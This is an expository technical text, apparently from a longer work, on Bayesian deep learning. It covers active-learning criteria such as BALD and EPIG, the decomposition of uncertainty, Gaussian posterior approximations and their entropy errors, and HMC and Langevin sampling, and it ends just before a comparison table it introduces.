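A label can give us a lot of information about the weights without improving the predictions we need. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) prove this with an extreme case in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*. A Gaussian process models a function whose values at distant inputs are almost independent, and we want to predict the function for inputs between 0 and 1. We measure it at M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². As M grows, the information these measurements give about the whole function grows without limit, while the information they give about its values at inputs between 0 and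 1 shrinks to zero.

With M = 10, the ten measurements already provide about 3.5 nats of information. But the nearest measurement to 1 is at 10, and the correlation between the function's values at those two points is only e⁻⁸¹.

Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore replace BALD with the expected predictive information gain (EPIG). EPIG is the mutual information between the candidate's label and the label of a target input, averaged over the inputs we plan to use the model on.

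In the two-weight model, suppose we can measure the output at either (1, 0) or (0, 10). BALD scores these at 0.005 and 2.308 nats, so it chooses (0, 10). If the sensor will never go off in use, that measurement is useless because it provides information only about w₂. EPIG scores it at exactly zero and chooses (1, 0), whose score is tiny but positive. But if we will have to predict the output at (1, 1), measuring at (0, 10) provides 0.339 nats about that output and is the better choice.

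The problem gets worse as the pool of unlabeled data grows, because a larger pool contains more odd inputs. In a test with two-dimensional inputs and a pool of 100,000 candidates, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that BALD did far worse than choosing at random, while EPIG performed well. EPIG also clearly beat BALD when a network had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s using a pool that contained all ten digits. Its lead was smaller when the task involved all ten digits. EPIG kept its advantage even when the researchers drew the target inputs from the pool.

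Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021), in *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning*, trace the idea to the same 1992 paper by MacKay, whose criteria included information about predictions. As an example of where it would matter, they say we may want predictions for complex human proteins but be able to determine the structures of only simpler ones.

Houlsby and colleagues reasonably argued that learning about the weights in general, as BALD does, is a sensible aim when we don't know in advance which inputs or decisions will matter. EPIG takes more computation for classifiers, because it involves many target inputs for each candidate. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) also notes that EPIG does not account for how new data would help set the model's hyperparameters, such as how quickly a function varies.

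When the task is known, though, the case for EPIG seems strong, and EPIG does not require a distribution over weights. *When, Where, How* (2026) applies it to pretrained models for tabular data while keeping their weights fixed. The method adds the candidate to the model's input with each possible label in turn, then computes the mutual information from how the model's prediction of the target's label changes.

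### Does disagreement measure ignorance?

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object to the decomposition. If we know nothing about a coin and treat every probability of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.693 nats. The average entropy with the probability fixed is 0.5 nats. The difference of 0.193 nats is the mutual information, which the decomposition counts as epistemic uncertainty. If we then learn that the coin has either two heads or two tails, the mutual information rises to 0.693 nats, the highest possible value, although we now know more. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

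Both numbers are correct for what BALD measures, which is how much we expect to learn from one more label. We learn everything about the trick coin from one toss, but very little about the bias of an ordinary one. It is a mistake to treat this expected gain as a measure of everything we don't know.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) makes the related criticism that the mutual information is only an estimate of how much unlimited data would reduce the uncertainty of a prediction, though people often treat it as the exact amount. The estimate can be far off. If the unknown coin lands heads 99 percent of the time, unlimited tosses would reduce the entropy of our prediction by 0.637 nats, but if it is fair, they would not reduce it at all. The figure of 0.193 nats is an average over what we currently believe about the coin, so its accuracy depends on those beliefs.

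The split can also fail in practice. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on between 1 and 100 percent of the available data. The noise in the data stayed the same, so the aleatoric estimate should have too. In most cases it instead began high and fell as the data increased, evidently because it included some epistemic uncertainty.

In another test, they trained classifiers to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. A Laplace approximation put almost all of the added uncertainty in the epistemic part, while an ensemble of ten networks divided it between the epistemic and aleatoric parts. The total was about five times higher with the Laplace approximation. The estimated epistemic uncertainty therefore depended heavily on how they approximated the posterior.

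Variance is an alternative to entropy. In the first cat example, the variance of the label is 0.25, of which 0.09 is noise and 0.16 comes from disagreement about the probability. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts this split because it is supposed to avoid the faults that Wimmer and colleagues found, but it doesn't avoid all of them. The disagreement is 0.083 for the unknown coin and 0.25 for the trick coin, so the person who knows more still gets the higher disagreement.

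*A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out that, for numerical outputs, variance can miss disagreement between weight settings. Suppose two settings are equally likely. One always predicts 0, and the other predicts −1 or +1 with equal probability. Both have a mean prediction of 0, so the variance between the means is zero. But a single label would reveal which setting is right, so the mutual information between the label and the weights is 0.693 nats.

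Mutual information is still commonly used despite these objections. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges its drawbacks but keeps it, partly because it has worked well for choosing training data and detecting unfamiliar inputs. Mutual information is a less reliable guide to accuracy. Linander and colleagues found that the relationship between accuracy and the two kinds of uncertainty depended on the network's design and the data set.

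### Making the weights as uncertain as possible

If untested weights can reveal unfamiliar inputs, making those weights as uncertain as the data allow might help. In *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization*, de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023) do this with a method called MaxWEnt. They argue that ordinary ensembles and Bayesian networks explore too narrow a range of weights, partly because weight decay and Gaussian priors favor small weights.

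MaxWEnt starts with a trained network and adds random noise to each weight. It keeps the trained values fixed and learns only the widths of the noise, by minimizing

average training loss − λ · entropy of the weights

where λ sets how much extra loss is acceptable in return for more entropy. This resembles variational inference with a flat prior over a large region, except that λ can be much larger than Bayes' rule would allow.

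For a linear model with squared error, the best width φ for each weight satisfies

φ² = λ / a²

where a² is the average square of the input attached to the weight. A weight whose input is always zero can become infinitely wide. In a deep network, the same reasoning applies to hidden units: the less the training data activate a unit, the wider the distributions of its outgoing weights. An unfamiliar input that activates the unit then produces widely varying outputs.

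Treating the weights separately misses combined changes that leave the output the same. For example, if two hidden units always have equal activations, raising one outgoing weight and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the output. A second version, MaxWEnt-SVD, uses a singular value decomposition of each layer's activations to find such combinations and widen the weight distribution along them. For linear models, de Mathelin and colleagues prove that this version gives at least as much entropy as the first for the same training loss.

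They tested whether the methods gave higher uncertainty to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. For eight standard regression data sets, they trained on the middle half of the data and treated the outer half as unfamiliar, then did the reverse. In a third test, networks learned to count vehicles in images from five traffic cameras and then received images from five others. The table gives the percentage of random pairs in which the unfamiliar input had a higher uncertainty score than the familiar one, so 50 is no better than chance.

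| Method | Outer half unfamiliar | Middle half unfamiliar | New cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary networks | 75.9 | 67.6 | 52.1 |
| Standard Bayesian network | 78.9 | 50.7 | 51.0 |
| MaxWEnt | 77.6 | 59.0 | 51.2 |
| MaxWEnt-SVD | 88.2 | 86.1 | 92.3 |
| Five MaxWEnt-SVD networks | 92.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |

In the camera test, with the threshold set to classify 95 percent of one group correctly, five ordinary networks misclassified 98.3 percent of the other group, while a single MaxWEnt-SVD network misclassified 29.4 percent. But the simpler version of MaxWEnt did no better overall than five ordinary networks. Extra entropy seems to help only if it is added to the right combinations of weights.

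The comparison also somewhat favors MaxWEnt. De Mathelin and colleagues tuned the standard Bayesian network to predict familiar data well, which they acknowledge encourages narrow distributions, but they fixed λ for MaxWEnt without tuning it that way. They ran each regression experiment only once. In practice, they maximized the sum of the widths instead of the entropy, because its logarithm made training less stable. The results therefore support widening the weight distributions more directly than they support maximizing entropy itself.

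A test on a large image classification benchmark with more than 30 competing methods used the simpler version of MaxWEnt because MaxWEnt-SVD did not yet work with convolutional layers. A single MaxWEnt network ranked second at detecting images that were similar to the training data but came from other data sets, and eighth at detecting very different ones. An ensemble of five ranked first and third on these tasks, respectively.

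The extra uncertainty makes predictions worse on familiar data. In the regression experiments, the average uncertainty interval for familiar inputs was more than 50 times as wide as that of five ordinary networks. When the outer half was unfamiliar, limiting the noise after training narrowed the intervals from a single MaxWEnt-SVD network to 1.19 times the width of the ordinary networks' intervals, with about the same predictive accuracy. De Mathelin and colleagues therefore recommend running the network twice, once with full noise to detect unfamiliar inputs and once with limited noise to make predictions for the rest.

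## How do Gaussian approximations distort the entropy?

Calculating the entropy of a posterior requires the evidence, which is intractable for a neural network. In *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) attribute this to the number of weights and to the network's formula, which is hard to integrate exactly.

The usual solution is to replace the posterior with a Gaussian. We can split the Gaussian entropy formula into two terms:

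h = (d/2) ln(2πe) + ½ ln det Σ

The first term depends only on the number of weights, d. The data affect the entropy only through the determinant of the covariance matrix Σ, which is small if the distribution is narrow in some direction. For a million weights, Σ has about 500 billion distinct entries, so most methods keep only part of it. The mean-field approximation keeps only a variance for each weight and treats the weights as independent.

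### Two correlated weights

Suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise, and x₂ equals −x₁ in all the training data. The data then constrain the difference w₁ − w₂ but not the sum. Each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with variance 1.9, and the data reduce the variance of the difference from 3.8 to 0.2. The exact posterior is a Gaussian in which each weight has variance 1 and the correlation between them is 0.9. The determinant of its covariance matrix is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and its entropy is 2.01 nats.

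The mean-field approximation with the lowest relative entropy to the posterior gives each weight a variance of only 0.19, which is the variance one weight would have if we knew the other exactly. The approximation's entropy is 1.18 nats, which is 0.83 nats too low.

Two independent Gaussians with the correct variance of 1 have an entropy of 2.84 nats, which is 0.83 too high. They also fit the posterior worse, with a relative entropy of 3.43 nats instead of 0.83, because the posterior is a narrow ridge along the line w₁ = w₂ and they put most of their probability off it.

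Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, separate the effect of shrinking the variances, which lowers the entropy by 1.66 nats in this example, from the effect of ignoring the correlation, which raises it by 0.83 nats. They prove that shrinkage has the larger effect for any correlated Gaussian posterior, so the mean-field entropy is too low, and that the shortfall equals the relative entropy between the approximation and the posterior.

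The total entropy can be nearly right even if every variance is badly wrong. If 1,000 weights each have variance 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.9, the mean-field variances are about 0.1. But the mean-field entropy is 268.1 nats, compared with the correct 272.2, an error of only 0.004 nats per weight. Margossian and Saul prove that the error per weight vanishes as the number of equally correlated weights grows, while the variances stay too small by a constant factor. Other patterns of correlation cause a much larger error in the entropy.

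### Variance, precision or entropy

A different measure of fit would give a different approximation, but none can get everything right. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, prove that if the weights are correlated, an approximation with independent weights can match at most one of three quantities:

- the variance of each weight
- the precision of each weight, which is the corresponding diagonal entry of the inverse covariance matrix
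- the determinant of the covariance matrix, which for Gaussians is equivalent to the entropy

The table applies several measures to the two-weight example. The Rényi divergences form a family between the two directions of relative entropy. The score-based divergences compare the slopes of the log densities.

| Quantity minimized | Variance of each weight | Entropy (nats) | What it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
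| Score-based, averaged over the approximation | 0.105 | 0.58 | None |
| KL(approximation ‖ posterior) | 0.19 | 1.18 | Precision |
| A suitable Rényi divergence | 0.436 | 2.01 | Entropy |
| KL(posterior ‖ approximation) | 1 | 2.84 | Variance |
| Score-based, averaged over the posterior | 1.81 | 3.43 | None |

Margossian and colleagues prove that the variances always come in this order when the posterior is a correlated Gaussian. With as few as three weights, minimizing the divergence in the first row can give one weight a variance of exactly zero, which makes the entropy minus infinity.

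The row with the correct entropy is little help in practice, because choosing the right Rényi divergence requires knowing the covariance matrix. The last two rows require averages over the posterior, which we don't have. Standard variational inference uses the second row because its average is over the approximation, which is easy to sample.

### Bayes by Backprop

Blundell and colleagues turned this into a practical training algorithm called Bayes by Backprop. Each weight has a mean μ and a number ρ that sets its standard deviation, σ = ln(1 + e^ρ), which is positive for any ρ. Each training step works like this:

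1. Draw a random number ε from a standard Gaussian for every weight.
2. Set each weight to w = μ + σε.
3. Calculate ln q(w) − ln p(w) − ln p(D | w), where q is the current approximation. On average, this is minus the evidence lower bound.
4. Calculate how this quantity changes with μ and ρ, and move both a small step in the direction that lowers it.

The second step expresses w as μ + σε because drawing it directly from q would hide its dependence on μ and σ. In this form, w is a smooth function of both, so ordinary backpropagation can compute the gradients.

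In terms of M, the quantity that weight decay minimizes, the gradient for μ is the slope of M at the sampled weight. The gradient for σ is

ε · (slope of M at w) − 1/σ

In the one-weight example with μ at its correct value m, the gradient with respect to σ is 100σε² − 1/σ, where the −1/σ comes from the entropy. This gradient averages zero at the correct width, σ = 0.1, but individual steps are noisy. Drawing ε = 0 gives a gradient of −10, while ε = 2 gives 30.

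The method only doubles the number of values to learn. On MNIST, it was about as accurate as dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

Training usually processes the data in batches, so the relative entropy to the prior must be divided among the batches. An equal division is valid, but Blundell and colleagues preferred to assign about half to the first batch, a quarter to the second, and so on. The prior then dominates early in each pass and the data dominate later.

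They also tried learning the prior's widths during training, which made the results worse. The prior has few parameters, which can change much faster than the many parameters of q, so the prior quickly fitted the poor initial weights and then held the network near them. They recommend fixing the prior in advance, which also makes the relative entropy easier to interpret.

### Variances inside the optimizer

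Adam, the standard optimizer for large networks, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, use a similar optimizer called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton). Instead of the squared gradient, IVON tracks an estimate h of the curvature of the average loss per example, and the variance of each weight follows from it:

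σ² = 1 / [n(h + δ)]

Here n is the number of training examples and δ is the strength of weight decay. At each step, IVON draws w = μ + σε and calculates the gradient g at w. It then uses g · (w − μ)/σ² as a new estimate of the curvature and updates its running averages. Finally, it moves μ against the sum of the average gradient and the weight-decay term, taking smaller steps where h + δ is large.

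The curvature estimate needs no second derivatives. If the loss has curvature c and its minimum is at μ, the gradient at w is c(w − μ). Multiplying this gradient by (w − μ)/σ² gives c on average, because (w − μ)² averages σ². In the one-weight example, h settles at 1 and δ is 1/99, so the variance is 1/(99 + 1) = 0.01, which is correct.

A single estimate can be negative, and an ordinary running average could then produce a negative variance. IVON prevents this with a small correction. If a is the current value of h + δ and b is the change that the running average would make, the new value is

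a + b + b²/(2a) = [a² + (a + b)²] / (2a)

This is always at least a/2, so the variance stays positive.

Shen and colleagues found that IVON matched or beat Adam when training large image and language models from scratch, using nearly the same amount of compute. This answers the objection that variational training doesn't work for large models, but IVON's Gaussian approximation still treats the weights as independent. In the two-weight example, even if IVON found the best approximation of this kind, each weight would have a variance of 0.19 and the total entropy would be 1.18 nats.

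### Training on slopes

*Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, 2026) replaces the evidence lower bound with a score-based objective. We can calculate the slope of the log posterior exactly at any weight vector because the slope doesn't depend on the evidence. In each round, the method draws weights from the current Gaussian and adjusts the Gaussian to bring its slopes at those points closer to the posterior's. A penalty keeps the Gaussian from changing too quickly.

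For a Gaussian posterior, this method gives the usual mean-field variances (0.19 in the two-weight example), so it underestimates the entropy by the same amount as ordinary mean-field. Score-based divergences can make variances collapse, but here each round averages over the previous approximation, so narrowing the new one can't hide a mismatch.

Kim tested the method with independent Gaussians on four data sets, using image classifiers with about 43 million and 305 million weights. In all eight comparisons, the classifiers' confidence matched their accuracy more closely than with standard variational inference, and their error rate was up to 1.2 percentage points lower. Both methods have the same solution when the posterior is Gaussian, so these gains probably come from easier optimization or from the posterior's non-Gaussian shape, and they are not evidence of a more accurate entropy.

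### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation adds a distribution after ordinary training:

1. Train the network with weight decay until it reaches a minimum of M.
2. Calculate the curvature matrix A, which contains the second derivatives of M with respect to every pair of weights.
3. Use a Gaussian centered on the trained weights, with the inverse of A as its covariance matrix.

A Gaussian approximation over d weights with precision matrix A has entropy (d/2) ln(2πe) − ½ ln det A. If the posterior is itself Gaussian, the full-covariance approximation gives the exact entropy, which is 2.01 nats in the two-weight example.

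MacKay calculated the whole matrix for the networks in the energy contest, which was practical with a few hundred weights. But a layer connecting 4,096 units to 4,096 others has 16.8 million weights, so the matrix for that layer alone has 1.4 × 10¹⁴ distinct entries.

The diagonal version keeps only the curvature along each weight's axis, measured with the other weights held fixed, and inverts it to get the variance. Both weights in our example have a curvature of 5.26, so each gets a variance of 0.19, as in mean-field variational inference.

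The Kronecker-factored version divides the network into layers and approximates each layer's curvature with two smaller matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other how the gradients at its outputs do. The approximate curvature for any pair of weights is the product of an entry from each. For the layer above, this takes about 16.8 million distinct numbers, hardly more than the diagonal version, and the inverse and determinant follow from those of the small matrices. Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* that it has attracted increasing attention because it is simple and scales well. It can capture correlations within a layer but not between layers, so it would still give an entropy of 1.18 nats if our two weights belonged to different layers.

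The last-layer version treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain and fixes all the others. Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a different modeling choice rather than a general solution. The last layer may have only a few thousand weights, so this version can often use a full covariance matrix. But the entropy covers only those weights. Including the fixed weights would make the entropy minus infinity, as it is for a point estimate.

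Errors in the covariance also affect how much the network seems to have learned. MacKay's number of well-determined parameters is

γ = d − α · trace(A⁻¹)

where 1/α is the prior variance and the trace is the sum of the posterior variances. With the exact posterior, the two-weight example has γ = 0.95, which makes sense because the data determine the difference but not the sum. With the diagonal version, γ is 1.8, as if the data had determined both weights. MacKay also used γ to set the prior, by dividing the sum of the squared weights by γ to get the prior variance. The diagonal approximation would therefore make the new prior variance about half what it should be.

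### Flat and negative curvature

If the curvature is zero in some direction, the determinant of A is zero and the entropy is infinite. Weight decay prevents this by adding α to the curvature in every direction, so a flat direction gets the prior's variance. This variance is correct for weights that the data don't constrain, such as the weight attached to the sensor that never goes off.

The Laplace approximation is wrong if the loss is flat only at the exact center. This happens in the model that outputs the product of two weights, a and b, when the observations average exactly zero. The approximation at a = b = 0 is then identical to the prior, so its relative entropy is zero, however many observations there are. With 10,000 observations and the uniform prior used earlier, the correct value was about 2.6 nats.

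The formula also fails when the curvature is negative in some direction. If the 10,000 observations average 0.01 and α is 1, the curvature matrix at a = b = 0 has eigenvalues of 101 and −99. This point is not a minimum, and the determinant is negative, so it has no real logarithm. Two negative eigenvalues would be more misleading, because the determinant would be positive and the formula would give an ordinary-looking entropy even though no Gaussian has such a curvature matrix.

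The Gauss–Newton approximation avoids negative curvature by dropping the output's second derivatives and keeping only products of its first derivatives. At a = b = 0 the first derivatives are also zero, so the approximate posterior is again the prior, with an entropy of 2.84 nats. The calculation no longer fails, but its result is determined by the approximation and the prior rather than the data.

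### Predicting with a straight-line network

The simplest way to predict with a Laplace approximation is to draw weights from the Gaussian and run the network with each draw, but the resulting predictions can be badly wrong. Suppose the observations of the product ab average 0.25, and training finds a and b both close to 0.5. The values of a and b that keep the product at 0.25 lie on a curve, but the Gaussian extends along a straight line. With 10,000 observations and a prior variance of 1, the Gauss–Newton version of the approximation gives products that average −0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.71.

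Linearized prediction replaces the network with its tangent at the trained weights:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; ŵ) + J(x)(w − ŵ)

where ŵ is the trained weight vector and J(x) contains the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. The variance of the output is then J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ. In the example, this gives a product of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.01, which is right. The tangent is flat along the straight line, so the large uncertainty in that direction has no effect. The entropy of the weights is the same in both calculations, although one standard deviation is about 70 times the other.

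Rodemann and colleagues go further and skip the weight posterior. Their method adds the network's own prediction to the training data as if it were a real observation, then refits the network. The log probability of that prediction is approximately

change in log likelihood + change in log prior − ½ · change in ln det(curvature)

The last term is the change in entropy of a Gaussian approximation to the weights. In the one-weight example, an extra observation increases the curvature of the likelihood from 99 to 100 and lowers the entropy by 0.005 nats, so the prediction is almost certain apart from the noise. A faster version estimates the changes without refitting. Both versions gave better-calibrated predictions than standard Laplace approximations on simulated and real regression tasks. The method needs only the change in entropy, but calculating it still requires an approximate curvature.

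### Narrow weights, wide predictions

Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, prove that mean-field predictions in linear regression are underconfident for familiar inputs, even though the mean-field variances of the weights are too small.

In the two-weight example, the output at the input (1, −1), which resembles the training data, depends on w₁ − w₂. Its exact variance is 0.2, but the approximation, which treats the weights as independent with variance 0.19 each, gives 0.38. At the unfamiliar input (1, 1), the exact variance is 3.8, and the approximation again gives 0.38. The approximation therefore overstates the variance of the prediction almost twofold where there are data and understates it tenfold where there are none.

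Odgers and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. The ratios of the mean-field variance to the exact variance along the principal axes of the posterior always average 1. Here they are 1.9 and 0.1. They also prove that, for independent Gaussian priors with equal variances, the mean-field variance averaged over the training inputs is never smaller than the exact one.

The effect can be extreme if there are many weights and the data vary in only one direction. Suppose every weight has an N(0, 1) prior, and we have 99 observations, each with noise of variance 1, of the sum of all the weights divided by the square root of their number. In the exact posterior, that combination has a variance of 0.01 and every other direction stays at the prior. The table shows the effect of the mean-field approximation. The relative entropies assume a posterior mean of zero; any other mean adds the same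 amount to every row.

| Posterior | Variance of the observed combination | Drop in entropy (nats) | Relative entropy to the prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, any number of weights | 0.01 | 2.30 | 1.81 |
| Mean-field, 2 weights | 0.02 | 3.92 | 2.94 |
| Mean-field, 1,024 weights | 0.91 | 47.2 | 2.11 |
| Mean-field, 1 million weights | 0.9999 | 49.5 | 0.002 |

With a million weights, the approximation captures almost nothing about the only combination of weights we observed, yet its entropy falls by more than 20 times the correct amount. Each weight's distribution narrows very slightly, and adding up the entropies counts the same information again for every weight. The relative entropy is instead too small, falling almost to zero, so neither number reliably measures what the data contributed.

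Odgers and colleagues simulated such a case with 1,024 weights. At familiar inputs, the exact prediction was narrow, but the mean-field prediction was almost indistinguishable from the prior's. They also trained two small neural networks with IVON to fit a sine curve. Both fitted it reasonably well, but the network with 512 units per layer had much wider uncertainty intervals than the one with 16. They call the network results preliminary because the proofs cover only linear models. Lowering the posterior temperature narrows the whole approximation, which can correct predictions at familiar inputs but worsens the overconfidence elsewhere.

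### Wide networks that ignore the data

In neural networks, even the average prediction can revert to the prior. In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) prove this for networks with Gaussian noise and odd activation functions, such as tanh, for which φ(−x) = −φ(x). As the layers become wider, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation approach those of the prior, apart from a constant shift if the output has a bias. The relative entropy to the prior goes to zero. The exact posterior of the same wide network does fit the data.

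A simple case shows that the independence assumption is responsible. Suppose a network has 10,000 linear hidden units, no biases, and N(0, 1) priors on its weights. The output is the sum of the units' contributions divided by 100, the square root of the width. We want to raise the average output at x = 1 from 0 to 1.

If the weights are independent, a unit contributes to the average only if both its incoming and outgoing weights have nonzero means. Moving enough means away from zero adds at least 100 nats of relative entropy, and this amount grows with the square root of the width. If the weights can be correlated, a correlation of 0.01 between each unit's incoming and outgoing weights has the same effect on the average and adds only 0.5 nats in total. With just a few observations, a better fit might outweigh an increase of 0.5 nats but not 100, so the mean-field approximation stays at the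 prior.

Coker and colleagues ran experiments with two observations, at −1 and +1. They found that the average predictions of tanh networks with more than about 1,000 units were within roughly 0.01 of the prior's. On several other data sets, the fit also got worse as the networks became wider.

The proof keeps the data set fixed while the width grows, and Coker and colleagues acknowledge that their numerical bounds are too loose for networks of normal size. They also construct a data set on which a wide ReLU network does not return to the prior. In their tests, however, mean-field ReLU networks still fitted the data less well as they became wider. This is a problem when comparing networks by relative entropy, because a low value may mean that the approximation failed to learn rather than that there was little to learn.

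### Uncertainty between clusters

If the data lie near x = −1 and x = 1 with nothing in between, a good model should be less certain in the gap. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that a mean-field ReLU network with one hidden layer can't be much less certain there, because the variance at any point in the gap is at most the sum of the variances at the two ends. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it can't exceed about 0.14 between them. The bound applies only to certain lines through the input space, including those that pass through the origin.

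This again follows from treating the weights as independent. For fixed incoming weights, the output variance is the sum, over hidden units, of the outgoing weight's variance times the squared activation. For ReLU units, each term is a convex function of the input, so the variance can't be higher in a gap between data points than on both sides of it. If the weights were correlated, their contributions could cancel near the data but not in the gap.

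Foong and colleagues estimated the exact posterior in two ways, with long random sampling runs and with the Gaussian process that a network becomes at infinite width. Both gave markedly more uncertainty in the gap than the approximation did, so the overconfidence came from the approximation rather than the model.

This matters when uncertainty is used to choose which data to collect. One experiment on a data set about ship engines started with five examples and added 50 more, each time choosing the one with the most uncertain prediction. The table gives the error on test data. Always predicting the mean would give an error of about 1.

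| Method | Uncertain examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitely wide network, one hidden layer, exact posterior | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mean-field, one hidden layer | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Mean-field, four hidden layers | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The mean-field network with one hidden layer did far worse when trained on examples it selected than on random ones. It kept selecting points at the outer edges of the data and missed whole clusters near the center.

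Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) argue in *Liberty or Depth* that assuming independent weights is less restrictive in deeper networks. Several layers with independent weights can together produce effects that would require correlated weights in a single layer. Their evidence includes results on large image classification benchmarks and comparisons with weights sampled from the posterior.

Foong and colleagues partly agree. They prove that with two hidden layers, a wide enough mean-field network can approximate any continuous pattern of means and variances, but training may not find a good approximation. In their tests, networks with more layers were still often about ten times too confident in the gap and somewhat too uncertain near the data. Odgers and colleagues found the same pattern in linear models. Even when Foong and colleagues started from an approximation with the right uncertainty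 in the gap, maximizing the evidence lower bound removed that uncertainty, so the objective itself seems to be part of the problem.

*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) defends depth with an example in which a three-layer mean-field network was clearly more uncertain between clusters, though less so than the sampled posterior. The example was found by trying posterior temperatures between 0.1 and 100, so it shows what a deep network can represent rather than what standard variational inference will find. Depth probably helps, but it is not a reliable fix on small regression problems.

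### Keeping some of the correlations

Since independence causes most of these failures, one response is to allow correlations without storing a full covariance matrix. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) writes each layer's weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices and puts independent distributions on their entries. Weights that depend on the same entry become correlated. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, using thin matrices with 16 columns reduces the number of uncertain values from 16.8 million to 131,072.

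Matrices of this form occupy zero volume in the space of all weight matrices, just as a line has no area. The differential entropy of the weights is therefore minus infinity, and their relative entropy to the usual Gaussian prior is infinite, even though the weights are still uncertain. The method avoids this problem by putting the prior on the thin matrices too and measuring relative entropy there. The result is finite, but it isn't comparable with the relative entropy of a network whose prior is on the weights themselves.

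## Can sampling, ensembles and dropout supply the entropy?

Gaussian approximations distort the entropy because they impose a shape on the posterior. Sampling produces a list of weight vectors distributed like the posterior, without assuming its shape, so we can estimate any average over the posterior, such as a prediction, by averaging over the list.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) builds this list with a random walk, comparing posterior densities to decide where to go next. It uses only the ratio of two densities, so the evidence cancels. As *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) explains, such methods need only a function proportional to the posterior. The likelihood times the prior is one such function, and it can be computed for any network. MCMC therefore doesn't calculate the evidence, which the entropy depends on.

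### A rolling ball

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weight vector as the position of a ball rolling without friction on a surface. The height of the surface at w is M(w), the quantity that training with weight decay minimizes. Each new sample takes three steps:

1. Give the ball a random push, by drawing a momentum for every weight from a standard Gaussian.
2. Simulate its motion in small "leapfrog" steps. Each one adjusts the momentum by half a step of the downhill slope, moves the weights a full step along the momentum, and adjusts the momentum by another half step.
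3. Compare the ball's energy, M(w) plus half the squared momentum, at the start and the end. If the energy has not risen, accept the new weights. If it has risen by Δ, accept them with probability e^(−Δ), and otherwise count the old weights again.

A perfect simulation would keep the energy constant and accept every move. The accept-reject step corrects for the errors caused by finite step sizes.

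In the one-weight example, the surface is a bowl of height 50(w − m)², and the ball swings back and forth with a period of 0.628. After a quarter of a period, its distance from m is one tenth of its initial momentum, wherever it started. That initial momentum came from N(0, 1), so the new weight is an independent draw from N(m, 0.01), which is the exact posterior.

A network has both wide and narrow directions. The sampler's steps must be small enough for the narrowest direction and its whole path long enough for the widest, so a single draw can take tens of thousands of steps.

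### Gradient descent with noise

Langevin sampling is simpler. At each step it moves the weights downhill and adds noise:

w ← w − ε · (slope of M) + √(2ε) · ξ

where ε is the step size and ξ is a fresh standard Gaussian number for each weight. Without the noise this is gradient descent, which would end at m in the one-weight example. The noise keeps the weight moving, and the long-run variance is 0.01/(1 − 50ε). With ε = 0.001 that is 0.0105, close to the correct 0.01, but with ε = 0.01 it is 0.02. An accept-reject step would remove the error.

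Calculating the slope from all the data at every step is slow. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) estimates it from a small random batch, as ordinary training does, and usually skips the accept-reject step. The random choice of batch adds extra noise. If the 99 observations have variance 1 and each step uses nine of them at random, the long-run variance is 0.0163 with ε = 0.001, which makes the entropy of a single weight 0.24 nats too high. Making the steps ten times smaller reduces the variance to 0.0106, but the sampler needs about ten times as many steps to cover the same range of values.

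### Sixty million passes through the data

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on networks of a practical design, regardless of how much computation it took. They wanted the best available approximation of the posterior to check less computationally demanding methods against, and did not recommend HMC as a way to train networks.

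Their main network was a 20-layer image classifier, trained on 40,960 images from CIFAR-10. They left out data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly altering the training images, because it leaves the likelihood unclear. For the same reason they replaced batch normalization, which makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch.

They set the length of each path to a quarter of the period of a ball rolling in the prior alone. With a prior variance of 1/5, that length is 0.702, which takes 70,248 leapfrog steps of 0.00001. Larger steps would have needed less computation, but in short trials the average acceptance probability fell from 72 percent at this step size to 22 percent at ten times the size.

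Every leapfrog step needed the gradient over all the training images. Three chains each produced 290 weight vectors, and Izmailov and colleagues discarded the first 50 from each. The run took about 61 million passes through the data, compared with 500 to train an ordinary network of the same design. A single draw took roughly an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips.

The table compares HMC's results with those of methods that need less computation. Agreement is the percentage of test images for which a method's most likely class was the same as HMC's. For HMC itself, agreement is between one chain and the other two.

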